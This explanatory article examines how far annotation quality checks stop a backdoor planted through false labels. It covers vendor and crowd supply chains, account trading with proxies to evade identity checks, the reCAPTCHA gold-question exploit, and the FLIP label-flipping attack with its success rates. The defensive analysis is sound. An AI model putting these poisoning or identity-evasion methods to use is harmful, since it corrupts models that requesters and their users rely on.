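# Malicious crowdworkers and annotation vendors: how far quality checks stop a backdoor planted through labels

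## How labels are bought and how a false label can carry a backdoor

Data annotation is the work of attaching labels to the examples from which a machine-learning model learns, and anyone who does this work is an annotator. A label may be the name of the object in a photograph, an outline around a surgical instrument, or a judgement that one of two chatbot answers is better (a preference label). Training adjusts the model so that its outputs match the labels, so whoever sets the labels influences what the model does. Companies that train models buy many of their labels from outsiders. Some are crowdworkers, who take small paid tasks through an open online platform. Others work for annotation vendors, companies that recruit and manage annotators and sell the finished labels. The organisation that orders the labels and trains a model on them is the requester.

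The best-known platform, Amazon Mechanical Turk, ran for 21 years and paid a few cents a task, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026). Amazon shut it on September 30, 2026. The closure also removed its workers from SageMaker Ground Truth, Amazon's service for ordering labels, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026). Much of the research on bad annotators studied people on that platform or similar ones, so its figures come from a workforce that has partly dispersed. Vendors have grown. Mercor, founded in 2023, hires lawyers, doctors and other professionals to produce training data. It took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Those figures come from a financial document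 that The Information saw and 茄子 (2026) summarised in Chinese in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*.

### The path of one label

To have photographs labelled, a requester collects thousands of them, decides which classes exist ("truck", "deer" and so on), writes the instructions and chooses a workforce. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (Tseng, Stent and Maida, 2020), a guide from the financial-data company Bloomberg, distinguishes three kinds of workforce: the crowd, vendors and the requester's own employees. Crowdworkers cost least and start soonest, but the requester can train them only through written instructions and has little way to supervise them individually. Vendors' staff can work with some non-public data and internal tools under a confidentiality agreement, and the requester can watch their work more closely. The guide allows only employees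 to handle personal information and other legally restricted data.

On an open platform, a crowdworker sees the photograph and the instructions and picks a class. The requester receives that answer with an account identifier and perhaps the time the task took. Platforms do not usually employ their own reviewers, so the label arrives unchanged and any checking is up to the requester.

A vendor adds people between the annotator and the requester. *Quality Assured* (Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues, 2024) studied how four annotation companies and Mechanical Turk annotated the same surgical images, using 924 annotators and 34 quality-assurance workers. At the companies, each annotator received a random share of the images and knew that someone would check the result. A quality-assurance worker then opened every annotation and could change it before delivery. The requester received only the reviewed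 version. Rädsch and colleagues could compare it with the original only because a software company that handled the projects gave them access to both. An ordinary requester who finds a photograph of a truck labelled "deer" cannot tell from the delivered file whether the annotator or the reviewer chose that label.

Many projects add more reviewers to the chain. Each one checks earlier work but is also another person who can write the final label. For *AIMS.au* (2025), a dataset of company statements about modern slavery, the vendor checked random samples and had a third annotator correct the answers wherever agreement fell below a threshold. The vendor for *StarFlow* (2025), a project that turns sketches into software workflows, put each annotation through at least three review stages. In *Scalable multilingual PII annotation for responsible AI in LLMs* (2025), which is about marking personal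 information in text, candidates needed a quality score of 85% to start work. At least two annotators then labelled each item, and an expert reviewer settled the items where they differed too much.

Requesters vary in how much of this they see. For *SAM 3* (2025), a model that outlines objects in images, the research team checked both the annotators and the vendor's quality staff, met the vendor weekly and answered its questions about ambiguous cases in a shared spreadsheet. The vendor still set the annotators' pay and gave each of them feedback. Annotators may know very little about the requester. Katya, a pseudonymous Mercor worker in 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language article on people who train AI models, had to accept a background check and monitoring software on her computer. She joined several hundred others who were writing model questions, ideal answers and grading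 criteria, and her work went on to further reviewers. Her managers referred only to "the client" and did not tell her whose model she was training or why. Such secrecy makes it harder for an annotator to target a particular company, but annotators still see the items they label and can mislabel some of them.

The requester ends up with one or more labels for the photograph. If there are several, an aggregation rule such as a majority vote combines them into one. The photograph and its final label then enter the training set, usually without any record of who handled them.

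### What a backdoor is

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger, which is a particular pattern, object or phrase. Researchers first demonstrated backdoors in neural networks in 2017, according to the survey *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021). In an example from *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023), the trigger is a small patch in each corner of the picture. The backdoored model labels an ordinary picture of a truck "truck", but it labels a picture of a truck with the four patches "deer". The truck is the source class, the kind of input the attacker wants the model to get wrong, and "deer" is the target label, the answer the attacker wants instead.

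Two numbers describe how well such an attack has worked. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs, without the trigger, that the model labels correctly. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that get the target label. If the requester tests the model on 1,000 ordinary pictures and it gets 930 right, its clean accuracy is 93%. If the attacker adds the four patches to 200 pictures of trucks and the model labels 190 of them "deer", the attack success rate is 95%. Guo and colleagues measure the attack success rate on triggered inputs from every class except the target, but an attacker who cares only about trucks would count only trucks.

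The attacker wants both a high attack success rate and a high score on clean inputs. Guo and colleagues treat normal performance on clean inputs as an equal requirement because it hides the backdoor. The requester's test pictures do not contain the four patches, so a backdoored model scores nearly the same as a sound one, and the requester has no reason to look further.

A backdoor gets into a model through ordinary training. In the standard version, the attacker adds a trigger, such as a patch, to some training pictures of trucks and labels them "deer". Training minimises error over the whole set, including the false examples, and the easiest way to fit those is to treat the patch as strong evidence for "deer". Guo and colleagues classify these attacks by who labels the pictures. In a corrupted-label attack, the attacker supplies both the pictures and their false labels, while in a clean-label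 attack the attacker supplies only the pictures and the legitimate trainer labels them.

Annotators usually control only the labels and cannot alter the pictures. Jha and colleagues showed that this can be enough, planting working backdoors in image classifiers by changing labels alone. For some years, annotators' lack of access to the pictures had looked like a safeguard, because nearly all known attacks needed doctored pictures.

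### Four kinds of bad annotator

Requesters have always complained about bad annotators, most of whom have no interest in backdoors. It helps to sort them by motive and by which items they mislabel.

Careless annotators want to do the job but do it badly because they are tired, rushed or have misread the instructions. Their errors cluster on hard and ambiguous items, with some scattered elsewhere. *Understanding Malicious Behavior in Crowdsourcing Platforms* (Gadiraju, Kawase and colleagues, 2015) found such workers in a survey of 1,000 crowdworkers, where over 6% gave valid answers but failed a simple attention check.

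Annotators who cheat to get paid without doing the work are usually called spammers, though researchers define the term differently. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) collects some definitions in which spammers answer at random and others in which they repeat a fixed pattern to finish sooner. In either case, the labels bear little relation to the items. Such cheating can be common. Rädsch and colleagues classed about 20% of the images from Mechanical Turk as spam, although they had admitted only workers with a 98% approval rate and more than 5,000 completed tasks. They found no spam at the four annotation companies.

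Some workers who cheat take care to hide it. In the survey by Gadiraju and colleagues, 568 workers passed both test questions, but 233 of them gave imperfect answers elsewhere. The researchers classed more than a fifth of the 233 as "smart deceivers", who follow the form of the instructions but enter useless content. They inferred motives from the answers, and they concede that no one can determine a worker's real intention from a response.

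The saboteur wants to make the dataset or the model worse. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), a survey of ways to combine crowdworkers' labels, separates spammers, who make no effort, from adversaries, who answer wrongly on purpose. *Multicategory Crowdsourcing Accounting for Plurality in Worker Skill and Intention, Task Difficulty* (2013) models intention separately from skill. In its model, an adversary skilled enough to know the right answer picks at random among the wrong ones. This leaves a strong pattern in the adversary's answers. On a yes-or-no task, a worker who is nearly always wrong is as informative as one who is nearly always right, and an aggregation rule can give the wrong answers a negative weight and use them to help find the right label.

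An annotator who plants a backdoor wants the finished model to make one particular error and no others. This annotator mislabels a few chosen items and labels the rest as well as possible. In the literature that Gadiraju and colleagues build on, malicious workers either sabotage a task or rush through it for money, but this annotator does neither.

In a hypothetical example, five annotators each label 5,000 pictures, 500 from each of ten classes. A good annotator mislabels 2% of them and a careless one 8%, with the errors spread evenly. A cheat picks every label at random, and a saboteur always picks a wrong class at random. The fifth annotator is as able as the good one but also deliberately labels 50 trucks "deer".

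| Annotator | Accuracy on the 5,000 pictures | Trucks labelled "deer" |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 98% | about 1 |
| Careless | 92% | about 4 |
| Cheats for pay | 10% | about 50 |
| Saboteur | 0% | about 56 |
| Plants a backdoor | 97% | about 51 |

The cheat and the annotator who plants a backdoor add roughly the same number of false "deer" labels to the training set. A requester who ranks annotators by accuracy would dismiss the cheat at once but rate the annotator who plants a backdoor above the honest but careless one. If the pass mark for this batch were 85%, the annotator who plants a backdoor could add another 600 false labels and still pass.

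Looking like a good worker is therefore part of the attack. A requester who dismisses an annotator may throw out all of that person's labels, including the planted ones. Some aggregation rules give more weight to annotators with a good record, so a record of honest work makes an attacker's few false labels count for more. At a vendor, a reliable annotator may become a reviewer, who can change other people's labels. The model's accuracy on clean inputs also matters, because a requester whose model performs badly will look for the cause in the data.

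A worker who cheats is trying to save effort, but hiding the cheating takes effort too, so a requester can tighten the checks until cheating is no longer worthwhile. An annotator who plants a backdoor loses nothing by labelling thousands of other pictures correctly, because the requester pays for that work.

### The usual checks

Requesters have three common ways to test labels. Redundancy means having several annotators label the same item, so that one person's error can be outvoted. A gold question is an item with a known answer, mixed into the work to check the annotator. Agreement measures how often annotators give the same label to the same item, often corrected for matches expected by chance.

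Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, examined 591 publications that introduced text datasets. They judged quality management to be good or very good in most of them, but subpar in about 30%. They also found frequent mistakes in how projects calculated annotator agreement and error rates.

Even when run well, these checks are suited to the problem requesters and researchers designed them for, which was annotators who are careless or cheat for pay. Those annotators make errors often enough to show up in a sample, and they have no reason to make the same errors as their colleagues. Later work extended the checks to saboteurs, including groups who coordinate their answers, but it still treated the harm as a general loss of accuracy. A buyer worried about backdoors needs to know how far redundancy, gold questions, agreement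 checks, the vendor's terms and an audit of what the vendor delivers constrain an annotator who is accurate almost everywhere and deliberately wrong in a few chosen places.

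## Find out who can actually set a label

A delivered file usually identifies an annotator only by an account number, if at all. To find out who could have labelled a truck "deer", a requester needs a list of everyone who could have set or changed that answer, along with any AI model they used. The last column of the table lists the evidence that would establish identity in each case.

| Who or what | Power over the label | Evidence of identity |
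|---|---|---|
| Account holder | Passes the sign-up checks and collects the pay | An identity document matched to a live face, with tax and payment records in the same name |
| Person at the keyboard | Picks the class | Face checks at unannounced times during the work, and device, network and typing records that fit the account holder |
| Subcontractor | Decides who does the work, and may run many accounts | Company registration, contract, payroll and a list of staff on the project |
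| Reviewer | Replaces the annotator's answer | Both versions of the label, each with a personal login and a time |
| Platform or vendor staff | Write instructions, assign items, edit the delivered file | Personal logins and a change history that the staff cannot alter |
| AI model | Writes or suggests the answer | For permitted use, the model's name, version and raw output; for secret use, only indirect signs such as speed and typing records |

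The vendor or platform holds most of this evidence, so the requester has to ask for it, preferably while negotiating the contract. The roles also overlap. An account holder may pay someone else to do the work, and a reviewer may also annotate.

### The account holder and the person at the keyboard

Outlier is a platform owned by Scale AI, one of the largest annotation vendors. To join, workers give their name and address, confirm a phone number, supply an identity document and tax details, and set up a payment method. *Scams and Shadow Workers*, an investigation by the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, describes how people get around these checks. Outlier pays local rates, so an account registered in Canada earns far more than one in Kenya. That difference supports a trade in verified accounts, which sellers advertise in Facebook and WhatsApp groups.

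The reporters tested the trade under two false names. As "Bartolome", with a Spanish phone number, they heard from a man with a Kenyan number who wanted to open an Outlier account in Bartolome's name. He connected through a residential proxy, which made his internet traffic appear to come from an ordinary home in Spain. Outlier texted the Spanish phone and asked for a photo of an identity document, and the reporters stopped there. The scheme depended on a real resident's genuine documents, so a check for forgeries would not have caught it.

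They advertised under the name "Tudor" for people to work on an Outlier account in return for 40% of its earnings. Six people in Kenya showed interest. One said he was already working on a Canadian account whose owner gave him half the pay. Another sent images of his work on an Italian account, including the address of the proxy he had used.

The size of this trade is hard to judge. The man who contacted Bartolome claimed to get ten false accounts a day ready for work, but he had an interest in saying so. When the reporters tried to buy an account for $70, the seller demanded another $30, then another $50, and never handed it over. Outlier catches some of these accounts. A man who said he managed a team of workers in Kenya complained that the company had blocked 40 of his accounts and he could not work out how.

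AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be certain that the people who sign up are the people who do the tasks. Outlier did not answer directly. It said that every contributor must pass identity verification before getting work, that it also uses behavioural signals and fraud detection, and that it investigates suspicious accounts and deactivates them where necessary.

Most people who trade accounts seem to want better wages, and AlgorithmWatch notes that families also share accounts in other kinds of gig work. But an attacker could use the same market to work under another person's name or to return after being dismissed. One person with several accounts could supply several of the supposedly independent labels on a single photograph. Some annotators already keep spare accounts in case a platform suspends one, according to *The Secret Life of Data Labelers*, an article from the education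 company DeepLearning.AI.

Checks during the work give better evidence than checks at sign-up. Outlier's practices became public in some detail on October 27, 2026, when the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, describes allegations that workers must send identity documents and a video of their face to a verification company, which repeats the checks without explanation. Up to 19 trackers allegedly record their keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds as they work. DiPLab, a research collective in Paris, found that the resulting file could be turned into a video of the whole work session. Scale rejected the allegations the next day, saying that it discloses its practices and contributors agree to them. Regulators had not established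 any wrongdoing by November, when Popular AI reviewed the case in *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (2026).

If the complaints are accurate, Scale holds much of what a requester would need to trace a false label to a person. Repeated face checks make it harder to rent out an account, because the owner has to be available for each check. A session recording could show whether someone chose "deer" after looking at the picture or pasted in an answer from elsewhere. A requester who wants such records would also need to consider whether the vendor may lawfully collect them, a question now before the European regulators.

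Identity checks don't stop an annotator from planting a backdoor under their own name. That person is the real account holder, so they pass every face, typing and address check. The checks do limit how many accounts one attacker can run and make it possible to trace the attacker later, which may deter some people.

### Subcontractors and open recruitment

A requester who has signed with one vendor may still have annotators from several companies. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by the technology workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and 15 interviews. It describes these workers as employed through "complex webs of contractors". Of those surveyed, 87% said they regularly received tasks they had not been adequately trained for. More than half of those with a time estimate for each task felt it was often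 too short to do the task accurately. Such conditions produce many honest mistakes, and a reviewer who sees a mislabelled truck among them has little reason to suspect intent.

One vendor's recruitment reportedly failed almost completely. In June 2025, the magazine Inc. published an investigation, based on internal documents and accounts from former contractors, of "Bulba Experts", a program that Scale AI was supposed to staff with specialists who would help train Google's AI systems. Landymore's summary of the investigation, *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, reports that contributors flooded the program with gibberish, false information and chatbot-written text between March 2023 and April 2024, and that many of them got paid for it. A former manager who approved contributors' work said that there were no background checks, that no one verified the degrees clients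 required, and that Scale's assignment team once added 800 spammers to the manager's group.

The countermeasures Landymore describes at Scale were crude. Some memos told staff to reject or remove contributors from particular countries, including Kenya, Egypt, Pakistan and Venezuela. Some of the spammers Scale caught came back by using a VPN, which hides a user's location. The Kenyan workers AlgorithmWatch interviewed would also have got past a country ban, because they used Canadian or Italian accounts with proxies in the same countries. A Scale spokesperson dismissed the story as full of inaccuracies and said the company had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before delivery.

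Even if Scale did remove all the spam, its safeguards might not have caught someone planting a backdoor. They checked for gibberish and copied text, and an attacker who does good work on nearly every item produces neither. If the former manager is right about vetting, such an attacker could have joined the program as easily as the spammers did.

### Reviewers, staff and anyone who can edit the instructions

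A reviewer can change labels from many annotators, and vendor staff can affect even more because they write the instructions, assign items to annotators and keep the lists of trusted workers. Someone who changes any of these can alter labels without opening a photograph. If someone adds a false rule about an unusual kind of truck to the instructions, every honest annotator who follows it will produce the same false label. Redundancy doesn't protect against this, because all the annotators have read the same instructions.

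Scale AI left some of these documents open to outsiders. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) reports that Business Insider reviewed 85 of the company's Google Docs, totaling thousands of pages. Anyone with the link could read them and could edit some of them. They included at least seven confidential instruction manuals for work on Google's chatbot, training material for Meta, and a set of 700 prompts for an xAI project. Spreadsheets listed contractors' private email addresses alongside ratings such as "high quality" and "cheating".

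Scale said it was investigating and had disabled public sharing of documents from the systems it manages. Ticong reports no case of an outsider changing an instruction or a rating. But read access alone would have helped an attacker. Vendors often hide the client's name from annotators, but some of these files carried Google's branding. The lists of rated workers would also have given an attacker the addresses of people the vendor trusted, who might then be bribed or impersonated.

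A requester can ask the vendor for the names of everyone who can edit the instructions, the assignment system and the worker ratings, and for a history of changes to each. It can also keep its own copy of the instructions and compare it with what annotators see. To check reviewers, the requester needs both the original and the changed version of each label they changed, because the delivered label alone does not show who chose it.

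### AI models that answer for the annotator

An annotator who pastes an item into a chatbot and submits its answer has let the chatbot set the label. Cox reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (September 2026) that this was common among contractors who rate and improve ChatGPT's responses. One contractor told Cox that colleagues used AI "all the time" and that employers constantly fired people for it. Another, who had used AI, showed Cox what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Some of these projects have more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document, so even a small share of cheats would be many people.

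Contractors who review other people's work look for repetitive wording, punctuation typical of chatbots and suspiciously fast answers. They may not use AI themselves or rely on AI-detection software, which is unreliable according to their instructions. They also must not tell annotators what made them suspicious, because annotators could then hide their AI use better. Two of Cox's interviewees worked for Mercor, which replied that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detecting misuse and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has broken the rule.

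These signs come from written answers. An annotator who asks a chatbot which of ten classes a photograph belongs to and then clicks on its answer leaves no text to examine, and statistical methods have less evidence to use. The main consequence for a requester is that three labels from three verified people may all come from one model. Any error that model makes on unusual trucks would then appear three times and look like agreement. If the chatbot had a backdoor, its false answers could pass into the new dataset even if the annotators were lazy rather than malicious.

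Some requesters may permit AI assistance and record it, so that they know which labels a model suggested and can have people check those separately. A ban is harder to enforce and leaves the requester with an unknown share of machine-made labels that look like human ones.

### How much one person may label

Once a requester has linked accounts to people, it can count how many labels each person sets. A few people often set most of them. When Anthropic collected conversations to train an early assistant, roughly 20 crowdworkers had produced about 80% of the data, an average of 4% each, by the time its researchers first reviewed the workforce, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Anthropic's first set of data contained about 86,000 comparisons between pairs of answers. If the same proportions held there, those 20 workers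 made about 3,400 comparisons each on average.

Anthropic chose which of these workers to keep mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, because that was easy to assess. It did not filter them by the quality of their labels. Its researchers later agreed with the crowdworkers' judgements about 63% of the time on average. Choosing randomly between two answers would give 50%, so a single judgement that looked wrong would not have been unusual. The crowdworkers also wrote the messages the model responded to, so they controlled part of the input as well as the label.

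*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that OpenAI used a similarly small group for the model that preceded ChatGPT, about 40 contractors hired through the freelancing site Upwork or through Scale AI. If they had split the work evenly, each would have supplied 2.5% of the data, but annotators seldom split work evenly.

*Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) measured how unevenly work can be divided among annotators, using three text datasets with annotator identifiers.

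| Dataset | Examples | Annotators | Share of the most productive annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 24% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 17% |
| MNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 10% |

Five annotators wrote about 70% of CommonsenseQA. In MNLI, the busiest annotator wrote nearly 39,000 examples, more than 36 times the average, even though the dataset's size makes it look the safest of the three.

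Geva and colleagues then tested whether models pick up the habits of individual annotators. They first trained BERT, a language model, to guess who had written each example, choosing among the five most productive annotators and "other". On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong attributions and missed ones, BERT scored between 0.76 and 0.91 for the top annotators of CommonsenseQA and 0.8 for the top annotator of OpenBookQA, but below 0.5 for those of MNLI. So BERT could often identify the author from the text alone in datasets where a few people had written most of the examples.

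In another experiment, the researchers removed some annotators from the training data and tested the model on those people's examples. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was up to 23 percentage points lower than with a random split of the same size. The other two datasets gave mixed results. The removed examples might have been harder, so the researchers moved 10% to 30% of a single annotator's examples back into training. Accuracy on the rest of that annotator's examples rose by 10 to 20 points in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, which suggests the model had needed to learn the person's style. In MNLI the change was marginal.

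These annotators had no bad intentions, and they wrote the questions as well as the answers. Someone who only clicks on "truck" or "deer" leaves far less style for a model to learn. Still, the study shows that a model can learn a regularity that one person introduced, and that an ordinary test may miss it if that person also contributed to the test data. Geva and colleagues recommend that different annotators produce the training and test sets. This also helps against false labels, because if the person who labelled 50 trucks "deer" also labelled the test pictures, the test could count the model's resulting mistakes as correct.

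An annotator can label a small share of a dataset and still control one class. Suppose 100 annotators each label 1,000 pictures, and 400 of the 100,000 pictures show a rare road sign. With random assignment, each annotator labels about four of the signs. If the vendor sends all 400 to one trained specialist, that person decides every label in the class while handling only 0.4% of the dataset. A requester should therefore count each annotator's labels within each class and ask whether annotators can choose or skip items.

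The simplest remedy is to cap how much anyone may contribute. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, draws on his work against abuse at Google to recommend either a cap or a rule that gives less weight to each further example from the same user. He also notes that limits on individual accounts and addresses encourage attackers to create or buy more of them. A cap on accounts will do little to stop someone who can rent ten, so the cap has to apply to people and therefore depends on the identity checks.

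### Campaigns of false labelling

Groups have tried to corrupt labels together, but in the two best-documented cases they were ordinary users, not paid annotators. In April 2009, members of Anonymous, a loose online group, were rigging Time magazine's poll of the world's most influential people. Time added reCAPTCHA, which made visitors type two distorted words to prove they were human. reCAPTCHA had the correct answer for only one of the words. The other, which could appear in either position, came from a scanned text that software had failed to read, and visitors' answers became its label.

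Music Machinery's *moot wins, Time Inc. loses* (2009) describes how the group tried to exploit this. Its members planned to type the known word correctly and enter the same vulgar word for every unknown one, until reCAPTCHA accepted that word as the right answer often enough for their voting programs to work again. The known word was in effect a gold question, and the group had worked out rules for recognising it, so members could pass the check while deliberately mislabelling the unknown word.

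The plan failed. Luis von Ahn, who led reCAPTCHA, said that the group had submitted about 200,000 answers, while the service handled over 400 million a week. He also said that reCAPTCHA showed each unknown word to several random users. Even if the group had submitted all its answers in one week, they would have made up only 0.05% of the total, and the chance that two users shown the same word both belonged to the group would have been about one in four million. Von Ahn estimated that the group would have needed at least 100 times as many answers to have any effect, and said that reCAPTCHA had further defences.

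Von Ahn was defending his own service, but the arithmetic supports him. It also shows that a paid annotator is better placed to influence labels. On average, each of Anthropic's 20 most productive crowdworkers supplied a share of the data 80 times as large as the reCAPTCHA group's share of answers. An annotator may also be able to choose tasks, whereas the reCAPTCHA group could not choose which words it saw.

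Gmail's spam filter learns partly from users who report whether a message is spam. Some of the most advanced spammer groups tried to exploit this by reporting large numbers of spam messages as "not spam". Bursztein counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018, but does not say how far they succeeded. The attackers wanted one profitable kind of error, which makes them more like someone planting a backdoor than like a vandal. However, they did not use a trigger. They tried to move the general boundary between spam and legitimate mail, and ordinary tests can detect such a shift. To catch these attacks, Bursztein advises comparing each new version of a filter with the previous one and testing it on a fixed set of known attacks and normal messages before launch.

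### Has a paid annotator planted a backdoor?

None of these incidents is a confirmed case of a paid annotator planting a backdoor. The closest is a contractor for various AI companies who told Cox that they sometimes chose the worst response on purpose to sabotage the training, and at other times chose at random. This was general sabotage with no trigger or target label, and the contractor doubted that it made much difference because hundreds of others were also rating responses. A less publicised case of a backdoor may exist.

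The lack of a known case is weak evidence that no annotator has planted a backdoor. The Bulba spam, the traded accounts and the AI-written answers became public because the work was visibly bad, the people involved talked to reporters or advertised openly, or documents leaked. An annotator who plants a backdoor does otherwise good work and has no need to tell anyone, and the finished model passes its ordinary tests. A requester who discovered the backdoor might well keep quiet, because announcing it would alarm customers and embarrass the vendor.

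Backdoors are probably rare compared with cheating for pay. Nearly all the misconduct described here has an obvious financial motive. A backdoor is useful to an attacker only if they can later feed triggered inputs to the finished model, and many annotators do not know whose model they are training. A requester should expect to meet many cheats before it meets one such attacker, but we can't estimate how many from these incidents. We also can't tell from them how well the usual checks work against a backdoor, because no one has published a record of attempts that the checks stopped.

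## Estimate what false labels alone can plant in a classifier

No real attempts are on record, so a requester has to judge the danger from experiments in which researchers play the attacker. They change some of the labels in a dataset, train an ordinary classifier on it, and measure its clean accuracy and attack success rate. The results depend mainly on how many labels the attacker can change and how freely they can choose them. Most of the experiments let the attacker change more labels, and choose them more freely, than a single annotator could.

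### How labels can teach a trigger that no picture contains

The easier case is a trigger that some training pictures already contain. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) gives the example of cloudy weather. If annotators label every picture taken on a cloudy day "deer", a model learns to treat clouds as a sign of deer, just as it would a patch.

A preset trigger, such as a particular pattern of stripes, is harder to plant because none of the training pictures contain it. A toy example shows why it is still possible. Suppose a picture has only two pixels, and the trigger brightens the first by 4 and darkens the second by 4. One truck has the values 6 and 5, and another has 5 and 6. The attacker labels the first truck "deer" and the second "truck". A simple classifier could learn by subtracting the pixel values of the "truck" picture from those of the "deer" picture, which gives it weights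 of 1 and −1. It scores a new picture by multiplying each pixel by its weight and adding the results, and a higher score favours "deer".

An ordinary truck with the values 5 and 5 scores 0. Adding the trigger changes the values to 9 and 1 and raises the score to 8, while the two training pictures score only 1 and −1. Neither training picture contains the trigger, but the two trucks in them differ slightly in the same direction in which the trigger changes a picture, and the classifier learned from their labels to associate that direction with "deer".

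Real networks are too complicated for an attacker to find the right pictures with such simple arithmetic, so Jha and colleagues wrote a program, FLIP, to search for them. The attacker first trains a backdoored model in the standard way, using doctored pictures, and keeps it as a private reference. Training adjusts a network's weights in many small steps, and each adjustment depends on both the pictures and their labels. FLIP searches for labels that would make clean pictures produce nearly the same adjustments as the doctored pictures did in the reference model. If the adjustments matched exactly, the requester's model would be identical to the reference model, including its backdoor. In practice they match only roughly, and the attacker uses only the false labels, or flips, that FLIP scores highest.

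Jha and colleagues tracked how the false labels changed the model during training. For roughly the first 200 steps, the labels moved the model in much the same direction as correct labels would have. The direction then changed abruptly towards that of the backdoored reference model, and the model's internal representations of the mislabelled trucks began to merge with those of deer.

FLIP does not simply pick the pictures that look most like the trigger. Jha and colleagues tried that simpler method, and it did little better than mislabelling trucks at random. So a person who looked through the flipped pictures might well find no visible pattern.

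### What FLIP achieved

The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset with 50,000 small training pictures, 5,000 from each of ten classes. The model was ResNet-32, a small image classifier. The trigger was a pattern of faint stripes that changed brightness by at most 6 levels out of 255, and the attacker wanted the model to classify trucks with the stripes as "deer". For comparison, Jha and colleagues also labelled randomly chosen trucks "deer".

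| False labels | FLIP: attack success | FLIP: clean accuracy | Random trucks: attack success | Random trucks: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 12.4% | 92.3% | – | – |
| 300 | 54.9% | 92.1% | – | – |
| 500 | 87.2% | 91.7% | 7.7% | 91.7% |
| 1,000 | 99.4% | 90.7% | 16.2% | 91.0% |
| 1,500 | 99.8% | 89.9% | 23.0% | 90.0% |
| 2,500 | – | – | 42.9% | 87.6% |
| 5,000 | – | – | 94.9% | 83.0% |

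FLIP needed false labels on only 1% of the pictures to make the model classify 87.2% of triggered trucks as deer. Clean accuracy fell by less than one point from the 92.4% achieved with correct labels. Jha and colleagues describe FLIP as the first attack, to their knowledge, to create a backdoor for a given trigger by changing labels alone.

The simplest explanation for the random-flip results is that the model learned to call trucks deer with or without the stripes, so the flips probably did not create a backdoor. CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 trucks, so 500 flips mislabel 10% of them, and the model classified 7.7% of triggered trucks as deer. With half the trucks mislabelled, it classified 42.9% of triggered trucks as deer. With all of them mislabelled, it classified 94.9% as deer, and clean accuracy fell by more than nine points, about as much as if the model got every ordinary truck wrong.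 A requester would notice this problem by testing the model on a few ordinary trucks. An annotator who wants to plant a backdoor therefore gains little by mislabelling trucks at random.

Jha and colleagues estimate that an attacker could run FLIP in just under one hour on a single graphics processor. It would be harder to get the pictures early enough to run the search before submitting any labels.

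### Where FLIP was weaker

FLIP's results depend heavily on the type of trigger. FLIP reached 95.3% with 300 flips when the trigger was a small patch in each corner of the picture. With a trigger that changed three pixels, it reached 10.8% with 500 flips and 29.9% with 1,500.

Attack success also depends on which model the requester trains. In VGG-19, an older and much larger network, the stripes triggered the attacker's label in 21.4% of cases after 500 flips and in 69.5% after 1,500. In these tests the attacker knew which model the requester would train. When the attacker prepared the labels for ResNet-32 but the requester trained the larger ResNet-18, the attack still succeeded in 60.0% of cases with 500 flips and 98.0% with 1,500.

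Starting from a large pretrained model helped more. In one test, the requester took a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, and trained only its final layer on the flipped labels. Attack success was 14.5% with 500 flips and 40.2% with 1,500. Many companies now adapt pretrained models similarly, so these figures may be closer to their situation than the headline result. But a 40% success rate is still unsafe, because an attacker who can submit several different pictures needs only one of them to work.

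### An independent check

*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,500 flips on the same dataset and type of model. With the striped trigger, the attack success rate averaged 99.73% over three training runs, compared with the published 99.8%. Clean accuracy was within half a point of the original.

For this test they used the false labels that Jha and colleagues had released, so it confirmed only that those labels work when someone else trains the model. They also ran the FLIP search themselves for three other pairs of classes: dogs classified as cats, cats as dogs, and cars as trucks. The attacks succeeded between 94% and 99% of the time. A model trained on correct labels already classifies about 6% of triggered dogs as cats, so ordinary confusion accounts for a small part of the dog-to-cat success rate.

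Dey and Islam did not reproduce the published result for the patch trigger, measuring 32.4% rather than 99.9%. But they put a patch in only one corner of each picture, while Jha and colleagues put one in all four. Dey and Islam acknowledge that the comparison was not fair and draw no conclusions from it about defences. The four-corner result remains unchecked, as do the results for smaller numbers of flips, other datasets and other models.

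Dey and Islam also found that 1,297 of the 1,500 flips were on trucks, about a quarter of all the trucks in the dataset, and that 1,209 of the false labels were "deer". The rest involved other classes, because FLIP searches the whole dataset for useful flips.

### How much of this could one annotator do?

Jha and colleagues present crowdsourcing as a main reason to worry about FLIP. They write that a group of colluding workers could easily mislabel a dataset without anyone noticing. In their main experiment, however, the attacker sees all 50,000 pictures and can change any label. None of their experiments divide the dataset among annotators.

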